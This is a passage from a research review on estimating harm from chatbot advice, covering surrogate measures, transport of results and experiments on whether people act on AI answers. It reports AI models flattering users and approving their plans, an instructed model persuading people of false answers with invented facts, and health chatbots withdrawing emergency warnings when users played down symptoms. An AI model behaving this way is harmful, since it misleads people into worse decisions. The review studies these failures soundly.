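Slow accumulation is harder to account for because the formula treats each conversation as a separate event. Suppose that every evening a chatbot agrees a little too readily that a user's colleagues are plotting against him, and after 60 evenings he resigns. A researcher would find a negligible chance of harm in any one conversation, and 60 of those chances would still add up to very little, even though the conversations together caused the damage. To detect this kind of harm, a study has to follow people over time instead of sampling conversations.

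Multiplying averages can also mislead when harm spreads between people, because it assumes that twice the behaviour does twice the harm. Yu and colleagues point out that some risks grow as they pass through a society, so twice as many failures on extremist prompts could cause far more than twice the damage.

### Carrying a result into a new setting

The worked example borrowed a rate from British participants and applied it to Claude's users. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this sort of borrowing is justified. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can combine the Los Angeles effects in proportion to New York's ages:

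`P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)`

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for those in New York. The notation do(*x*) means that researchers assigned the treatment rather than just observing who took it. Suppose the treatment helps 10 per cent of younger people and 30 per cent of older people. It would then help 16 per cent of people in a city where 30 per cent are older, and 22 per cent in a city where 60 per cent are older.

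This transport formula can also adjust the rate at which people follow advice to match Claude's mix of topics. In the British trial, the rate was 73.0 per cent for health, 64.8 per cent for careers and 70.5 per cent for relationships. These topics make up 27, 26 and 12 per cent of Claude's guidance conversations. Weighting the British rates by these shares gives about 69 per cent.

But this result covers only 65 per cent of the conversations. The rest concern money, law, parenting and other subjects for which the trial has no rate to reweight. The overall rate could be anywhere from 45 per cent, if nobody followed Claude's advice on those subjects, to 80 per cent, if everybody did. A behavioural study that excludes medicine has the same problem, because reweighting can correct for too few medical questions in the sample but not for a complete lack of them. A researcher who wants a single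 number must assume that the model or its users behave in medicine as they do in some other domain, and defend that assumption with evidence from elsewhere.

Even for the domains that both studies cover, the formula works only if the rate within each domain is the same in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and skills predict the response to treatment only because they correlate with age. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills younger, a New Yorker may be younger than a Los Angeles resident with equal skills and therefore respond differently, so reweighting by skill would give the wrong answer.

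The topic of a conversation may have the same defect. Luettgau and colleagues recruited from the general population and did not study people in crisis. Claude's health conversations may include more people who are seriously ill or cannot afford a doctor. "Health" may therefore describe a different group in each study, which matters if the seriousness of a problem affects whether people follow advice.

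Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers like to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Many scope statements fit this description. Writing "our results may not hold in medicine" is easy and looks prudent, but it only declares a threat. Stating what would have to be the same in medicine for the results to hold would be more useful, because readers could then check whether it is.

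### When an easier measure replaces the outcome

A medical trial that measures deaths may need thousands of patients and many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. A measure used in place of the outcome people care about is called a surrogate. Sycophancy and expressed confidence are surrogates when someone uses them to judge which model will do people less harm.

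Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* restates the criteria as four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
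3. The outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth condition is the most demanding, because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. A cancer drug that shrinks tumours but has life-threatening side effects violates it, since the side effects change survival without changing the tumour. Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may predict heart disease well enough to compare two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not well enough to compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

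In August 1989, four months after this article appeared, cardiologists heard the preliminary results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (Lauer, 2018, *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*). Doctors had reasoned that drugs which suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. To test this, researchers enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress, and randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. They stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying.

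The final analysis of those two drugs, which NEJM Journal Watch summarises, followed patients for an average of ten months. In that time, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Arrhythmia, the cause of death the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) puts survival after one year at 90 per cent with the drugs and 95 per cent without them.

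The doctors had measured the heartbeats correctly, and the drugs did suppress the irregular ones, at least at first. If irregular heartbeats were only a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, suppressing them should not have affected survival. The additional deaths suggest that the drugs also did damage in some other way, which the measure did not capture. The final report could not explain the mechanism.

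A treatment can do harm even without such a side effect. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes treatments that make people worse off even though they improve the surrogate and improving the surrogate helps people on average. Suppose 75 of a chatbot's 100 users hold a mistaken opinion and 25 are right. When the chatbot disagrees with them, each mistaken user gains one point and each of the others loses two. If it disagreed with everyone, users would gain 25 points in total, so disagreement helps on average. Now suppose a new version disagrees with 20 more users than the old one did, all of whom were right. It scores as less sycophantic, but its users lose 40 points in total.

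### Sycophancy and confidence as surrogates

Applying Prentice's conditions requires naming a treatment first. In the table, the treatments are two changes a developer might make, and the outcome is the number of users who come to harm.

| Condition | Sycophancy, when one version of a model replaces another | Expressed confidence, when a developer trains a model to hedge more |
|---|---|---|
| The change affects the amount of harm | Unknown without outcome data | Unknown without outcome data |
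| The change affects the measure | Yes, in one case: on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests | Easy to bring about and to check |
| Harm depends on the measure | Plausible, if flattery leads people into decisions they would otherwise avoid | Plausible, if people act less on hedged answers |
| The change affects harm only through the measure | Unlikely, because a new version also differs in knowledge, tone and persuasiveness | Doubtful, because hedging may also make people ignore correct advice |

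Anthropic notes that many things change between model generations, and a comparison of sycophancy rates alone would miss the effects of the other changes.

Measures of confidence have a similar weakness. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and that 15 of those 20 are unhedged, the proportion that Sadi and colleagues found. The developer then trains it to begin every answer with "I think". The number of unhedged wrong answers falls from 15 to zero, but the model still gives 20 wrong answers. Users who learn that the phrase means nothing will ignore it, while those who distrust hedged answers will now also distrust the 80 correct ones, including, perhaps, correct advice to go to hospital.

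The conditions are easier to meet in a controlled study that makes only a narrow change. If researchers kept a model's factual content the same and altered only whether it praised the user, fewer effects could bypass the measure. The result would apply to that kind of change, but not necessarily to a comparison between two companies' models.

Many statisticians find Prentice's standard too strict. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes it as very high and probably unrealistic, and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* considers the definition sound but impractical for most trials. A surrogate that fails the fourth condition but captures most of a treatment's effect may still predict the outcome well enough for a decision, especially if waiting for the outcome would lead to deaths.

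Researchers have therefore developed less absolute methods, which *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) reviews. In one popular approach, researchers collect many trials and check whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also had a larger effect on the outcome. From this relationship they can calculate how much the surrogate must improve before they can expect any improvement in the outcome. Finding that patients with a better surrogate live longer within a single trial isn't enough, because a correlation across patients misled the doctors in the heart-drug case.

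Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the same idea to products built on language models, with each change to the product in place of a trial. For each past change, a company compares the effect on its automated test score with the effect in an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. If the two effects correlate strongly enough, the company can use the score alone to decide on the next change of the same kind.

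Schultzberg tried this on 183 changes from an archive of experiments by the website Upworthy. The test score predicted the real effect only weakly, although both measurements were precise. The method recommended an A/B test for every change. This result shows that a precise score can be a poor guide to what users do. It does not show that sycophancy scores are poor predictors of harm, because the archive contains no data on injuries.

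Random measurement error can also make a link look weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the score explains 60 per cent of the variation in the true effects, but random error in both measurements reduces the observed figure to 24 per cent. Autograder errors can even reverse the result of a comparison. If an autograder is equally accurate for the old and new versions, its mistakes change only the size of the measured difference. If it is less accurate for one of them, perhaps because the new version flatters more subtly, the version that flatters more can appear to flatter less. A larger test would make this wrong result more precise without correcting it.

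Applying this approach to sycophancy would require a series of changes to a model, each with a measured effect on sycophancy and on users' lives. The company would also have to keep collecting outcome data. Once it starts to release changes based on a score alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect users, and the score could stop predicting the outcome without anyone noticing. Schultzberg proposes choosing some of the approved changes at random and running the experiment on users anyway.

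## Do people act on AI answers, and does it depend on the stakes?

Bad advice usually does damage only if somebody acts on it. Researchers can study how often people act on a chatbot's advice by asking them what they did, asking them what they intend to do, or watching them make a choice. These methods can give very different results, even within one experiment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots in real conversations, distinguishes trust, an attitude towards an adviser, from reliance, a choice to depend on one. Most of the evidence comes from experiments because chat logs seldom show what users do afterwards.

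### Personal advice in the UK trial

The previous section's figure on how often people follow relationship advice came from a trial that Luettgau and colleagues ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 people in Britain chose health, careers or relationships as a subject, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to a 20-minute conversation with one of nine versions of GPT-4o. Eight versions discussed a personal problem, and differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, asked for specific recommendations, or included personal details about the participant. The ninth, a control, discussed hobbies. About 95 per cent of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

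Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5 per cent of those who had talked about hobbies, where the chatbot also made suggestions. The second figure suggests that many people will report following a chatbot even when little depends on its advice, perhaps because the suggestions are easy to follow or because they want to please the researchers. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer that seemed desirable. Because no group went without a chatbot, the trial can't show how many people would have seen a doctor or rewritten their CV anyway.

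The trial also provides little evidence on whether people follow dangerous advice. A second model checked each reply before the participant saw it and had the chatbot replace any that looked harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09 per cent of all replies to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. The advice participants followed was therefore mostly sound, so a high rate of following it is no cause for alarm. It was also uncertain which replies were harmful. The filter was trained on ratings from clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, whose agreement with one another was only slight to fair, although the researchers dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples.

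At the follow-up, well-being no longer differed between the two groups. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. In every condition, about 6 to 8 per cent of participants crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety on short questionnaires. This is some evidence that one filtered conversation doesn't commonly lead to lasting distress. It doesn't show whether people's decisions were good, which might take years to become clear.

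### Serious problems and drastic advice

Luettgau and colleagues measured both the severity of the participant's problem and the stakes of the advice. They combined the participant's own rating of severity with an autograder's. They used autograders to judge the stakes, based on how consequential the suggested action was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Sending a message counted as low stakes, and getting divorced as very high.

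People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems and least likely to follow advice about very severe ones, though even then 62 per cent said they had followed it. The stakes of the advice made no reliable difference, and more than 60 per cent of participants followed advice that the autograders rated as high or very high stakes. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not rely less on a chatbot when the stakes are higher, so developers should build in safeguards instead of counting on users' discretion.

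The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect of higher stakes on following advice was negative, but its 95 per cent interval (−0.17 to 0.01) just included zero. Most participants raised fairly minor issues, and so few received very high-stakes advice that the researchers left seven of them out of a graph.

Advice on a severe problem also isn't necessarily drastic. Someone with severe anxiety may have followed advice to walk every morning. The correlation between severity and stakes was only 0.18, so the 62 per cent doesn't measure how many people took a serious risk on a chatbot's advice.

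The researchers did not assign the stakes at random either, which they note would be ethically very difficult. Someone who has half decided to resign may be more likely both to bring up the subject and to resign afterwards. Still, if people protected themselves by ignoring chatbots whenever a decision was important, the rate at which they acted on the answers should have fallen steeply as the stakes rose, and it did not. The trial is decent evidence against relying on people to protect themselves in this way.

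Researchers can randomise smaller stakes, such as money. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which only some participants had money at stake. Those participants asked for AI advice much less often and were more willing to say they did not know. Among participants who received AI advice, having money at stake also increased the share of correct answers. So people can become more careful with a chatbot when their answers have financial consequences. But AI advice still made them less willing to say they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and they had money at stake.

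It is unclear how far this extends to medicine or law. Participants in an experiment know that a mistake will cost them money, but a patient who asks about a harmless-looking mole may not realise that anything is at stake, and so may not take extra care.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a behavioural study of 11 models with three experiments on 2,405 Americans. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The experiments then tested how such affirmation affects people.

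In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an approving or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the approving group's average minus the critical group's, with the percentage change in brackets.

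| | Imagined dilemma, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also preferred the approving chatbot. In the live chats and the first of the imagined dilemmas, they trusted its competence and integrity 6 to 9 per cent more, and they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. A company that trained its models on users' ratings would therefore have a reason to keep the flattery.

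The effect on willingness to repair was about a third as large for real conflicts as in the first set of imagined ones. People may be harder to sway when they could lose a friend than when the quarrel is a stranger's. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the length of the exchange, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having something to lose. The live chats also didn't cover the most serious conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in a preprint of the same title that they deliberately chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress.

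The experiments also had no neutral group, so the gap between the two chatbots could have arisen because approval made people less willing to apologise, because criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out "neutral" replies because they found that participants often took them as approval. The results are strong evidence that a chatbot's verdict changes what people intend to do, but they do not show that users of a flattering chatbot behave worse than people who never asked for advice.

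The ratings measure intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. An exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict came a little closer to measuring behaviour. In these letters, 75 per cent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval. Writing a letter for a researcher is easier than apologising in person, but it requires more than marking a scale. The paper's title, which refers to intentions, describes this evidence more accurately than the abstract's description of sycophancy as "widespread and harmful".

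People do not seem to be good at discounting flattery. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval changed their judgement about as much as the supposed person's did. Participants also rated the approving and critical chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford's account of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*.

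### A decision with real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether advice changes a choice with a real cost. They entered participants in a £97 lottery and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, promising to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including about 150 who served as the human advisers.

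The model affirmed the participant's plan in 87 per cent of chats, and human advisers did so in 47 per cent. Participants also trusted the model more, with an average rating of 5.64 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for human advisers, and found its advice more convincing. Yet the average donations were not reliably different:

- £25.80 after advice from the model
- £28.30 after advice from a person
- £30.40 with no advice

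Advice may have affected donations even though the experiment found no reliable difference. People who talked to the model gave £4.60 (about 15 per cent) less on average than those who received no advice. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent interval from about £10 less to about £1 more. The experiment rules out a very large effect on the average donation, but not one that a charity would notice if millions of donors asked a chatbot before giving.

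Maier and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the model's advice against no advice it was 2.37, meaning the observed donations were 2.37 times as probable if the advice made no difference as if it did. Someone who began with even odds should now put the probability of no effect at about 70 per cent (2.37 ÷ 3.37). The Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect is predicted by the hypothesis that advice makes a difference. Maier and colleagues used a standard setting that gives considerable weight to large effects. The same donations would have distinguished less clearly between no effect and a small effect.

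The model's own advice helps to explain why donations changed so little. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 runs. It named an amount in about 64 per cent of its conversations with people, averaging £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the model adapted to each person's views. Someone who had tested the model without a human participant would have expected it to press people to donate all the money.

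An adviser that approves of what people already planned will seldom change what they do. This makes the donation result easier to reconcile with the experiments on apologies, in which Cheng and colleagues compared approval with criticism. In the donation experiment, the model challenged the participant's plan in none of its chats, and human advisers did so in 3 per cent of theirs. Donations might well have been different in a third group that talked to a critical adviser.

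Flattery can therefore matter even when it doesn't change average behaviour. Suppose a user plans to put her savings into a single company and would do so without any advice. A chatbot approves of the plan, and she loses the money. Whether the flattery harmed her depends on whether we compare it with no advice or with good advice, which might have prevented the loss.

In the donation experiment, only a lottery winner had to pay, so the expected cost of generosity was small, and there was no correct amount to give. The experiment shows how people made one immediate decision about charity, which is very different from deciding to stop taking a medicine.

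### When the assistant is consistently wrong

A quiz with correct answers allows a stricter test, because researchers can tell when somebody has followed bad advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

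The third experiment was the hardest test for the model. On the last question, it argued for the wrong answer after the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence (95 per cent on average). The model had been either right about all four earlier questions or wrong about all four, and only some participants had learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many of those who talked to the model abandoned their correct answer.

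| | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row is not statistically reliable. Without feedback, whether the record was perfect or always wrong made no detectable difference to how many people gave in, but people who got feedback learned quickly.

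This matters for high-stakes domains because feedback there is often late or unclear. A person who chooses a pension on a chatbot's advice may not discover the mistake for 20 years, and a patient who recovers may not know whether the advice helped. Jones and colleagues make the same point about financial, dietary and career advice. Even a user who is careful because the stakes are high needs some way to tell good advice from bad.

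People could sometimes detect a false argument on its merits, but mainly when they were already sure of the answer. Across the four experiments, the model was about equally persuasive for true and false answers when participants were 50 per cent confident. When they were 90 per cent confident, arguments for true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. But people tend to consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of, which is where participants were least able to detect false arguments.

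Conversation was also much more persuasive than a bare statement. In the third experiment, 42 per cent of participants who talked to the model adopted its answer to the last question, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw only a message stating which answer was correct. In the fourth, a newer model succeeded in 83 per cent of conversations, while human advisers with the same instructions succeeded in 65 per cent.

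The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, so these figures do not estimate how often people accept a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. They also paid nothing for correct answers, and most participants were students with no personal interest in the topic. The randomised money experiments suggest that people would have been more careful if they had something to lose by being wrong. Jones and colleagues did not test this, and they list it as a limitation.

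### Does expressed confidence change what people do?

Sadi and colleagues found that most wrong answers came without a hedge, as the first section described. Hedging would protect users only if it changed their decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their own decisions was more closely related to the AI system's certainty than to whether its advice was correct. They were more confident when the system's certainty was high than when it was low, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and also more confident when the advice was correct. Certainty accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in confidence that other factors in the analysis left unexplained, and correctness for about 3 per cent.

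*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, looked at behaviour as well as confidence. It compared several ways to display a model's uncertainty. One display marked uncertainty on individual tokens (the words and word fragments that make up a model's text), another gave a single rating for the whole answer, and a third marked uncertainty on the relations described in the answer.

The token display made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors. It also left their confidence in their final answers unchanged, while the two coarser displays lowered it. When the display marked uncertainty on relations, people clicked on fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have used the uncertainty markings as a substitute for checking. For a question about a drug dose, that could be worse than having no warning, although the experiment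 did not measure such consequences.

Accurate confidence scores also don't show users which answers are wrong. If a model marks 100 answers as "70 per cent certain" and 70 of them are right, a user who knows this can trust the answers to the right degree but can't pick out the 30 errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions.

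*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour, and that making advice harder to use can reduce reliance on good and bad advice alike. It describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it.

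### Personalised models and repeated use

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but many people use the same chatbot every day. In the UK trial, giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the share of people who said they followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The other two variations in the chatbot's instructions had no reliable effect.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a longer experiment at Google DeepMind, found a different pattern among 992 people who discussed relationships with a model on five consecutive days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant, and a third, the ordinary version, had no personal information. After the first day, participants were roughly 0.4 standard deviations less receptive to advice from the two personalised versions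 than from the ordinary one. Receptiveness then rose in all three groups, and by the fifth day the gap between the questionnaire version and the ordinary one had roughly halved.

Personal knowledge alone does not explain the initial gap, because participants were also less receptive to the memory version on the first day, when it had nothing to remember. The researchers suggest that its instructions on how to personalise, which the ordinary version lacked, may explain the gap.

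Perceived competence, usefulness and closeness also increased over the five days, at similar rates with and without personalisation. Repeated use apparently mattered more than personalisation, so a single session may understate how receptive regular users become. However, the analysis includes only people who finished, and those who disliked the model may have been more likely to drop out. Everyone in the experiment used a model, so it can't show how attitudes would have changed without one.

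At the end, participants did a task that tested reliance more directly. The model suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and the researchers led participants to believe that a bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. People who had used the personalised versions accepted no more impossible suggestions than other participants did. This is mildly reassuring, though accepting an impossible use for a household object is very different from accepting bad advice about a marriage.

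### Why reports, intentions and choices disagree

Several of these experiments measured both what people reported and what they did.

| Experiment | What people reported | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | More trust in the model than in human advisers | Gave similar amounts of money after either |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | Rated an assistant that had been wrong four times 2.5 out of 7 for reliability | Adopted its next answer 61 per cent of the time |
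| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | More reliance on the AI when it marked uncertain relations | Agreed with it no more often, but checked less |
| Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues | Equally intimate conversations with and without memory | Revealed personal information at a faster-growing rate to the model with memory |

Self-reports err in both directions. Participants' ratings would lead us to overestimate the model's influence relative to people's in the donation experiment, and to underestimate the unreliable assistant's influence in the quiz. So no simple correction, such as subtracting a fixed amount from every self-report, would let us predict behaviour from attitudes.

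This is partly because a choice depends on more than the adviser. In the donation experiment, the amount people planned to give before the chat strongly predicted what they finally gave. In the first quiz experiment, participants were least sure about the last question, and guessing alone would have led them to switch about 40 per cent of the time. Someone with no idea of the answer may follow an assistant they distrust because they have nothing better to go on.

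The measures also capture different things. Suppose a man plans to give £20, a chatbot tells him that £20 is generous, and he gives £20. Asked later, he can truthfully say that he followed the advice, and he may say that he trusts the chatbot. But he would have given £20 anyway, so comparing him with people who received no advice would show no effect. The 75.6 per cent in the UK trial and the small difference in donations could both accurately describe the same kind of user.

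Intentions may also differ from what people later do, because stating an intention takes no effort. Someone can mark "very willing to apologise" and then find the telephone call too embarrassing. Another person might feel entirely in the right on Monday but apologise on Friday because he misses his friend. The experiments on apologies measured people immediately after the chat, so they can't show which happens more often.

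When studies observe choices made with real money, participants have a financial reason to answer sincerely, and a no-advice group lets researchers estimate what the advice changed. But the choices are usually small, immediate and designed by the researchers. The UK trial asked about more important decisions, covering weeks of participants' actual lives, including their health and marriages. However, it relied on their memories, which are a weaker measure of behaviour than observed choices.

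The most useful experiment for estimating the chance of action in the harm formula would randomly assign people with a real decision to make to use either a chatbot or their usual sources of help. It would then check appointments, bank transfers or other records to see what they did. Filtering out harmful replies could make such an experiment ethical even for fairly serious decisions, but it would then measure only the influence of acceptable advice. The Oxford medical trial has this kind of comparison group, but its participants worked through invented cases.

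## Does testing the model alone predict what happens with real users?

The Oxford trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested the same language models with and without human users. Three doctors wrote ten medical cases and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one case, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

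The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants imagined that they had the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions they suspected. The conditions they named counted as a correct answer if at least one was on the doctors' list.

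Given the full text of each case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. They also did worse than the control group, whose odds of success were 1.76 times as high. (These figures put the control group at no more than about 48 per cent.)

The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The reported statistics imply that each chatbot group was within about two percentage points of the control group on this measure. Choosing the right level of care bears more directly on harm than identifying the condition does, because a patient can go to the right place without knowing what is wrong. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model's high score doesn't guarantee any benefit to its users, but it isn't evidence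 that chatbots led people to more dangerous choices than a search engine would have.

### How the right answer got lost

The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in a chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

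The models probably did worse in conversation because they depended on what participants told them. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of a model with a case. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

A small omission by a user may greatly change a model's advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. One pair of chats can't show that the missing detail caused the difference, since a model may answer the same message differently on another try. The models also made mistakes unrelated to omissions. One focused on a passing mention of Saudi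 Arabia, and another gave a participant the Australian emergency number.

The loss was even larger between the chat and the final answer, where roughly half or more of the participants whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left it out. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per chat on average, and 34 per cent of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant, so they would have done almost as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

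Participants worked from a written description, and nobody was ill. Someone with a real headache knows where it hurts and has more reason to keep asking questions, but a frightened person may describe symptoms badly or play them down, so the gap could be smaller or larger among real patients.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often cite medical exam results as evidence that a model is ready to give health advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with its users' results. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent.

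Simulated patients gave different results from real users, although they seem closer to real use than testing the model alone. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a case and let it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations in total. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did. They also varied much less than people, choosing the right level of care either every time or never in 26 of the 30 pairings of model and case.

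The simulation also poorly predicted which cases people would find difficult. When simulated patients did ten percentage points better on one case than on another, human participants did only two or three points better at choosing the level of care. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human performance.

Simulations fail in similar ways outside medicine. *ChatBench* (2025) found that simulated users could not reproduce human mistakes and so greatly overestimated how well people would do with a model's help. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulation underestimated how well customer-service models performed on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. It was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular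 English and Indian English.

Simulations can be improved by training the simulator on real chats, which brought its results closer to those of real users in *ChatBench*. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users with detailed profiles rated assistants for maths tutoring and document writing much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. Such ratings can help a developer predict which assistant people will prefer. They are weaker evidence of what people will decide, since people can like an assistant and still leave its best suggestion out of their answer.

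Simulated users can also try to persuade a chatbot that an emergency is not one, which would be unethical to test with real patients. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people in India, South Africa and Kenya use through WhatsApp. Local experts checked the simulated users against samples of real conversations. Simulated users are unrealistically cooperative by default, so the team had to specify that some would play down their symptoms.

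In the simulation, the chatbots recognised emergencies at first but sometimes withdrew their warnings when the user played them down. One agreed that a baby moving less at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal" after the user remarked that babies sleep a lot. An exam question would not have revealed this failure. But the simulation can't show how often it happens in practice, because that depends on how often real patients argue this way.

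### Would newer models do better?

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would do any better. None of the later studies below repeats their design with 2026 models, but together they suggest what might change.

If the main obstacle is what users leave out, a more knowledgeable model won't help much unless it also asks better questions. *SymptomAI* (2026) offers some evidence for this. In that study, an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, interviewed real users about their symptoms, and newer Gemini models then made diagnoses from the transcripts. The newer models' diagnoses were consistently better, but only slightly. This isn't quite a fair test of the newer models, because they couldn't ask their own questions.

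*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) also treats the Oxford result as a failure to draw out the patient's story, which is normally a doctor's job. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

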